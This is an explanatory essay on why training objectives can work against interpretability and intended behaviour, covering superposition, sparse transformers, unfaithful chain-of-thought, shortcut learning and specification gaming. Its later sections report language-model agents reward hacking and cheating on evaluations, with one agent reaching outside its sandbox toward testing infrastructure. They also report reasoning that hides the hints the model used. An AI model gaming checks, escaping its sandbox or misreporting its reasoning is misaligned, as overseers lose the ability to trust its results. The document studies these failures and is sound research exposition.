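A neural network would be easier to understand if each neuron responded to one thing, such as a dog's snout, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. Suppose that each feature is on (1) or off (0), that each is on 5 per cent of the time, and that they are independent. The network has to squeeze both into one number $h$ and then recover them. It can give the features opposite signs:

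$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat x_1 = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat x_2 = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If only the first feature is on, $h = 1$ and the network recovers 1 and 0. If only the second is on, $h = -1$ and it recovers 0 and 1. The network fails only when both are on, because they cancel and $h = 0$, which happens $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25$ per cent of the time.

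The alternative is to reserve the neuron for the first feature, so that $h = x_1$. A person can then read the neuron easily, but the network cannot detect the second feature, which is on 5 per cent of the time. The best it can do is output the second feature's average value every time.

We can compare the two designs by their average squared error when each feature is on with probability $p$. The shared neuron is wrong by 1 on both features with probability $p^2$, so its error is $2p^2$. The reserved neuron has an error of $p(1-p)$, the variance of the feature it does not represent.

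| How often each feature is on | Error of the shared neuron | Error of the reserved neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For rare features, the loss conflicts with readability, because the design that is harder to read has about a tenth of the error. For features that are on more than a third of the time, the readable design has the lower error. Elhage and colleagues found a similar sharp switch when they trained small networks, and the result depended on how rare the features were and how much each one mattered to the loss.

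With only two features, a person could still learn to interpret the neuron by its sign, but this gets harder as the network stores more features. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, so most features affected both dimensions.

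A network's internal numbers can be hard to read even without superposition. Suppose one layer passes on the numbers $a$ and $b$, each with a clear meaning. A second network could pass on $a+b$ and $a-b$ instead and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. The two networks would give identical outputs for every input and so have the same loss, which leaves no reason to expect training to return the one with meaningful numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe the general version of this freedom for word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words. Applying a ReLU to each number separately removes the freedom and somewhat favors features that line up with individual neurons.

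### Superposition in large models

Language contains a huge number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models contain information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million words. A model that reserved a neuron for each such person would need far more neurons than it has.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how much superposition lowers loss. They trained small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. When all the features shared the available dimensions, each doubling of the width roughly halved the loss. Four families of openly available language models showed strong superposition and followed the same pattern. Nobody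 retrained those models without superposition, so the evidence that it lowers their loss is indirect.

It may also matter less for interpreting models than the small networks suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activity into cleaner features. They found that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the autoencoders' features, and used them to trace how a model produced particular outputs. So part of the difficulty may come from researchers' tools rather than the model.

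### Training with most weights at zero

If superposition makes networks hard to read, developers could try to train networks that use less of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by limiting the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code with the usual cross-entropy loss, but after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Having so few connections per neuron makes it harder for a model to spread one concept over many neurons.

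To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when they froze the rest at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same pre-training loss.

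Some circuits were small enough to follow completely. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which their held-out loss had not revealed.

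Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser raised its loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered its loss and made it more interpretable, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

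Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on sentences from simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But the circuit-finding method sometimes returned a circuit that the model did not really use. Drori tested it on a nonsense task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and it found a circuit with about 30 parts and more than 95 per cent accuracy.

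In another test, a model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits used the second rule, which fits the search data but is not what the model does. Drori had replaced the removed parts with zeros instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less accurate descriptions of the model. This criticism applies to the search method and does not settle whether sparse models are easier to understand.

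*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined that question without searching for circuits. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, and the researchers checked the rule on new text. If the rule was right, restoring the weight only where the rule applied should repair most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should repair little.

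| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

So the sparse models were easier to describe by this measure as well, but most of their non-zero weights still had no reliable description.

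Limiting the number of active neurons may sacrifice less than limiting the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories and let only the eight most active neurons in each layer pass on a signal. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe what the neuron responded to and then use the description to predict whether it would be active on 20 new examples, a task on which guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

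| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the smaller dense one. From 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times the width to reach the same loss. That would be a small increase if it held for large models, but these had only five layers and were trained only on simple stories.

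### Written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader could use this text to understand the model without examining its neurons, but only if the reasoning is legible, meaning that a person can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it describes what led the model to its answer.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training gives no direct credit for readable reasoning. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. One response shows that $17 \times 20 = 340$ and $17 \times 4 = 68$, then adds them to get 408. Another contains fragments of three languages but also ends with 408, so both earn a reward of 1.

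The objective still affects some of what the model writes, because the model uses its earlier text to work out the rest. Training strengthens any text that makes a correct answer more likely. Rewarding correct answers will therefore encourage clear steps if they help the model calculate, but it won't favour them over an unreadable shorthand that helps just as much.

Training a model on human explanations doesn't guarantee that its own explanations will be faithful either. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions that earned a high reward, and a second learned to explain those actions from explanations given by human players. The second model's objective rewarded explanations that resembled the players', whether or not they reflected how the first model chose its actions.

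In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Further training on correct answers alone made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. This looks more like ignoring faithfulness than working against it, since the training did not reduce faithfulness but stopped improving it long before the reasoning was reliable.

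Training can make a model's reasoning less legible. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes an earlier version, trained by reinforcement learning without human-written examples of reasoning, whose text was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers then added a reward for staying in one language, and performance fell slightly, which suggests a mild conflict between legibility and performance. Arun Jose's 2025 study of 14 models, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that many of them wrote unreadable passages and then gave a readable answer. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent when the models could use only the legible parts, so the unreadable text contributed to their answers. But when Jose sampled several responses to the same question, the less legible ones were no more accurate, so there was no sign that unreadable text worked better than readable text would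 have.

These experiments tested models from 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones. The reward for a correct answer is still the same whether the explanation is honest or just convenient.

### Equal loss or equal budget

Whether ordinary training works against interpretability depends on how much limits on model size and computation matter. Gao's sparse transformers had the same pre-training loss as the ordinary transformers they were compared with, and two of Korznikov's models also had the same loss as each other. If developers could use as many neurons and as much computation as they liked, the loss would not favor either model in such a pair. But developers have limited resources, and within those limits the less readable network usually reaches a lower loss, so ordinary training does work against interpretability in practice for large neural networks. For a table of criminal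 records, a list of three rules takes almost no computation to run, so the loss is close to neutral and interpretability mainly requires the analyst's time.

This could change if sparse networks needed less computation. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition saves neurons, but most models are limited by computation. If inactive neurons required no computation, a developer could split a neuron with two meanings into two neurons without adding any, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. Mixture-of-experts models already save some of this computation by running only some groups of their neurons for each input. Korznikov's network does not, because it calculates the activity of all 8,192 neurons in a layer before keeping the top eight.

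Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, making sparse training more efficient would not resolve the conflict for those tasks, because any model that a person could follow would be worse at them.

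## How do models reach the right answers for the wrong reasons?

When people can't follow a network's computation, they have to judge the network by its answers, which can be right even if it isn't using the rule the designer wanted. Hooker illustrates this with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic.

### The horse that watched the questioner

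Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could add, read, name musical notes and work out dates. Hans also answered other people, so von Osten was evidently not giving secret signals.

In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither heard the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum. They then repeated the test with both numbers known.

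| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |
| Finding a given word among several placards | 14 of 14 right | 0 of 12 right |

Large blinders had the same effect. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when the questioner was in view and 6 per cent when he was not. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that he was cueing Hans without knowing it. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the correct number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

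A horse that calculates and a horse that watches the questioner's head will both tap the right number as long as the questioner knows the answer, so more successful demonstrations would not help to tell them apart. Pfungst had questioners ask sums they didn't know the answer to. They couldn't signal the answer, so only a horse that calculates could reliably tap the right number. He alternated these with questions whose answers the questioner knew, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the horse's failures.

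Such a test works only if it removes the cue. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, did. In an earlier trial with smaller blinders, Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans had looked around them, and in those doubtful cases Hans was right 72 per cent of the time. Anyone who counted them as cases where Hans couldn't see would have concluded that he needed no visual cue.

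### Four sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain this problem in machine learning with four nested sets of decision rules. The largest set contains every possible rule, the second contains the rules that fit the training data, the third contains those that also pass a held-out test, and the smallest contains those that also match the designer's intention. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but does not match the designer's intention, so it fails when conditions change.

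One example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller.

| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | New positions | New sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
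| Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Use the position | works | works | fails | works |
| Count the white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Use the shape | works | works | works | works |

A simple fully connected network learned to tell stars from moons by their position. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance. One stress test is not enough, because moving the shapes would not have exposed a network that counted white pixels.

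Developers usually create a held-out set by splitting one collection of data at random, so both parts contain the same regularities, including accidental ones. If a cue agrees with the correct answer in 95 per cent of the collection, a model that uses only that cue will score about 95 per cent on the held-out part. A larger held-out set from the same collection would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal that the model relies on the cue.

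Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger data sets still contain such cues. Which cue a network uses depends on its inductive bias, including the simplicity bias described earlier. Image networks, for example, rely heavily on texture and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

### Pastures, hospitals and story endings

The most familiar example of a shortcut is recognising a cow by its pasture. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show that a commercial image tagger correctly labelled a cow on an alpine meadow but did not find one on a beach. They use those few photographs only as an illustration. For their experiment, they used 57,868 pictures from 20 automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then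 tested it on pictures from the same sites on other days and from nine new sites.

The network misidentified 19.1 per cent of the animals at familiar sites and 41.0 per cent at new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to show little except the animal, the errors fell to 8.1 and 19.6 per cent. The surroundings therefore probably matter, although cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture. With cropped pictures, the error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also differ between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

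In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues came closer to Pfungst's test. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. They scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

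Knowing the hospital is enough for a high score on this measure. About 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. In about $0.92 \times 0.80 \approx 74$ per cent of random pairs, then, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from the NIH. In most other pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital system, and a guess is right half the time. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the test X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861.

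The network trained on both hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. On X-rays from Mount Sinai alone it scored 0.805, almost the same as a network trained only there, and on those from the NIH alone it scored 0.733, slightly less than a network trained only there. Its combined score was high largely because it included comparisons between patients at different hospitals. A separate network could tell which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians placed on the patient, which appeared in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the system.

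Zech and colleagues then built new data sets that varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Score at the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
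| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on held-out data from the same sources and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern was the same whichever hospital system had more pneumonia. Using the hospital as a cue improved the score, so the objective conflicted with the intended rule, unlike in the star-and-moon task, where the shortcut and the intended rule scored equally well.

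Text can contain similar cues. In one test, a model reads a short story and chooses the better of two endings, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Hooker's slides cite work by Cai and colleagues, who removed the stories, trained a model on the endings alone and reached 72.5 per cent. People must have written the right endings differently from the wrong ones. *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, 2018) reports a new version of the test with some of these biases removed. The best model on the old version did worse on the new one.

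### Medical questions without the images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to six large models that accept both text and images. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, first with the accompanying scans and photographs and then without them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on those from *JAMA*. Many of the questions describe the patient in enough detail to answer from the text, so these results alone don't show that the model used a shortcut.

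Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, such as "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so guessing should be right 20 per cent of the time. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Different order | 70.9 | 32.0 |
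| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9 | 20.0 |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered only ten fewer questions correctly after the order changed. That drop could be chance, though the other models' scores also fell. The last row gives clearer evidence, because irrelevant options made the questions easier for a model that could see the image, but GPT-5 without the image did no better than guessing. Its earlier advantage must have depended on the original wrong options. The model may have seen these questions during training, or the options together may have hinted at the answer.

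GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4 per cent without the images because it usually refused to answer. A doctor would want a model to refuse when it has received no scan, but a refusal counts as a mistake in the accuracy score.

In a further test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The model was still using the images to some extent, since 51.7 per cent is well above guessing.

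In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found similar results for four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tests of general and medical image understanding. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. That figure includes lucky guesses. One of the tests has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that is normally right 80 per cent of the time would keep 62.5 per cent of its accuracy by guessing at random. The models also often described the missing images in detail, and their written reasoning looked no different from reasoning about real images.

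Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every general-purpose multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. A model can therefore get the top score on this test without seeing an X-ray. The text-only model had the advantage of training on the same style of question, though, and its success doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

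Models can answer some questions about an image correctly without seeing it, and telling them that the image is missing can hide this. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse on most kinds of question than when they left the image out without saying so. Test designers often use such guesses to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

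### Why the loss permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much cross-entropy loss a model can save by using the image. If $Q$ is the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer, the best model that ignores the image and the best model that uses it differ by

$$L_{\text{text only}} - L_{\text{with image}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose that the answer to one kind of question is "no" 95 per cent of the time, and that the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "no" a probability of 0.95, and its average loss is

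$$-(0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05) \approx 0.20$$

A perfect model that uses the image has a loss of 0. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a model that ignored the image would have a loss of 0.69. Using the image therefore lowers the loss, but only slightly when the answer can usually be guessed from the question. If the training data never include a missing or mismatched image, the way the model responds to one has no effect on the loss.

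Ahmed and colleagues added such cases to the training data. They paired each question with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained the model to decline unless the image was the proper one. Across 15 trained versions of ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to an unsupported answer was 45 to 88 per cent before this training and 3 to 18 per cent after it. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. The retrained models also declined some questions that had the correct image. One model did so 3.5 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on the random seed.

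### Is a shortcut just a valid pattern?

One could object that these models did nothing wrong. Mount Sinai's X-rays were more likely to show pneumonia, and a doctor would also consider how common a disease is at a particular hospital. On this view, a shortcut is a valid statistical pattern, and any fault lies with the people who collected the data. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis partly agree in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020). They write that position and shape are both "valid solutions" to the star-and-moon task as the network receives it, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

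Zech and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When both hospital systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. Better data removed the problem without any change to the loss. But a pattern can be valid in the data and still be useless for the task. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to decide which patients there have pneumonia, and the hospital doesn't help distinguish them because it is the same for all of them.

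In addition, people can balance only the cues they know about. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100 per cent accuracy whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or the wards, where pneumonia was more common. They discovered only after looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours.

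The rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its training data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, unlike the fully connected one, could not have used position to tell stars from moons. Researchers disagree about how much to change the data and how much to change the model, as a later section discusses.

Some misleading patterns hold at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead. It might do well on X-rays from any hospital, yet miss the condition in untreated patients in an emergency department.

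## How do trained agents score well without doing what was wanted?

The X-ray networks learned from a fixed set of images, so at worst they picked up a convenient pattern already in them. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result, and the objective scores that behaviour. The agent can therefore come across ways of scoring well that its designer never considered.

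Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. When a system does this to earn a reward or pass a check, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

### The boat that didn't need to finish

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race boats around a course. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. However, the game awards points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on this score, which they had assumed would reflect how well it raced.

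The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average, it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

Rewards for hitting targets are a form of reward shaping, in which developers give an agent small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. DeepMind points out that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, every situation $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, and a move earns the difference between the new value and the old one (leaving aside any discount for later rewards):

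$$\text{reward for moving from } s \text{ to } s' = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose potential-based shaping gives the boat one point for each unit increase in $\Phi$, the number of metres of the course it has completed, and takes one away for each unit decrease. Moving from 100 to 130 metres earns 30 points, and drifting back to 100 loses them. Any circle ends where it began, so it earns nothing. In CoastRunners, hitting a target only adds points, so if each of the three targets in the lagoon is worth 10, every lap earns another 30. Potential-based shaping would have removed the reason to circle, but it needs a reliable measure of progress, which is easier to find for a race than for a task such as writing good software.

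### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers used in place of what they wanted. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about central banks that steered by monetary statistics. Among ordinary players, points probably reflect racing skill fairly well, because both come from driving round the course. The agent trained to score points took the boat to a part of the game where points no longer reflected racing skill.

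Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A policy $\pi$ is a way of behaving, and $J(\pi, R)$ is the total reward $R$ that it earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

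$$J(\pi', \tilde R) > J(\pi, \tilde R) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi', R) < J(\pi, R)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

A proxy may be unsafe even if its only flaw is that it leaves something out. Suppose a robot's owner wants the kitchen and the bedroom cleaned. The true reward is the number of clean rooms, but the proxy counts only the kitchen.

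| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

Among these four policies, the proxy is unhackable, since no change that raises it lowers the true reward. It becomes hackable if the robot can vary its behaviour from day to day. If the robot cleans the bedroom every day and the kitchen on half the days, its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. If it stops cleaning the bedroom and cleans the kitchen on 60 per cent of days, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 while the true reward falls to 0.6.

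Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If an agent can mix behaviours in any proportion, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or, trivially, both rank every policy in the same order. The result applies to trained networks because they normally sample their actions from a probability distribution. Limiting an agent to a finite set of policies makes useful unhackable proxies possible, as in the table.

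A hackable proxy may do no harm in practice, because training may never make the change that does the damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a narrower definition that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. For the boat, the base policy could be the behaviour of human players, who finish races. A boat that stopped for extra targets and so finished slightly later than they did would be a borderline case, but one that circles a lagoon clearly does worse.

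### What search does with a better-paid mistake

Shortcuts and specification gaming have a common cause. An objective scores results, so the designer's intention affects training only if it changes the score. A simplified picture of reinforcement learning shows where they part. Suppose that an agent sometimes behaves as intended and sometimes not, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the unintended behaviour by the ratio of the two rewards:

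$$\text{odds after } t \text{ rounds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{r_{\text{unintended}}}{r_{\text{intended}}}\right)^{t}$$

For the boat, the ratio is about 1.2 if human scores stand in for the intended behaviour.

| Ratio of rewards | Share of unintended behaviour at the start | After 25 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
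| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Agents can learn shortcuts that earn reward in training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward during training. When two behaviors earn equal reward, training doesn't change the agent's initial tendency toward one or the other, so which one it learns depends on its inductive bias.

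When an unintended behaviour scores higher than the intended one, training can make it dominant even if the agent first found it by a rare accident, and longer training makes this more likely. A better search method tries more behaviours, so it is also more likely to find the unintended one. Objectives can favour some shortcuts in the same way the boat's objective favoured its unintended behaviour. The pneumonia networks, for example, scored higher by using the hospital as a cue.

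The two failures differ in how a developer can detect them. If someone moves the coin, the agent that runs right stops earning its reward, and its low score reveals the problem. A boat that circles for targets would keep its high score on any course with a similar lagoon. Stress tests that measure only the score can therefore expose many shortcuts but will miss successful gaming, which developers can detect only by measuring the true goal separately. The usual remedies differ too. Training on levels with the coin in different places can teach the agent to seek the coin rather than run right, whereas more practice on the same course would only make the boat better at circling.

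### Language models that pass the test

Language-model agents can write and run programs, search the internet and use other software. Developers often score their work automatically, for instance by checking whether a program passes a set of tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several developers' models got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring or the set-up. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, the agent could usually see exactly how the scoring worked, which may explain much of the difference. The models probably understood that this was not what was wanted, because they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

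It takes work to decide whether an agent has cheated, unless the task has no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this idea, altering the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for the sum of two numbers, a test might require the answer 6 for 2 and 3. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes must have violated the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of altered problems.

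Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in solvable tasks. Its cybersecurity tests hide a string of characters in a simulated computer system, and models have to find it without breaking certain rules. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a language model review the complete record of each attempt. All five models compared tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The reviewer may have missed some cases, so AISI treats these rates as minimums.

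One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model attempting it ran a program outside AISI's systems to try to reach the testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI also found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models METR observed a year earlier disavowed cheating more strongly, though some of AISI's models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

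Unclear rules could explain some cheating, and Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how much difference explicit ones make. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts, which gave $22 \times 23 \times 3 = 1{,}518$ attempts. With the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating. The share they solved honestly was therefore

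$$41.5\% \times (1 - 0.371) \approx 26.1\%$$

The basic prompt did not forbid cheating. A prompt that listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more often under at least one of the stricter prompts.

### When a model learns that cheating is acceptable

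In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether learning to cheat on programming tasks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they trained a model on documents that described some reward hacks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs, chosen because they were vulnerable to those hacks. They tested the model on six kinds of misbehaviour outside these tasks.

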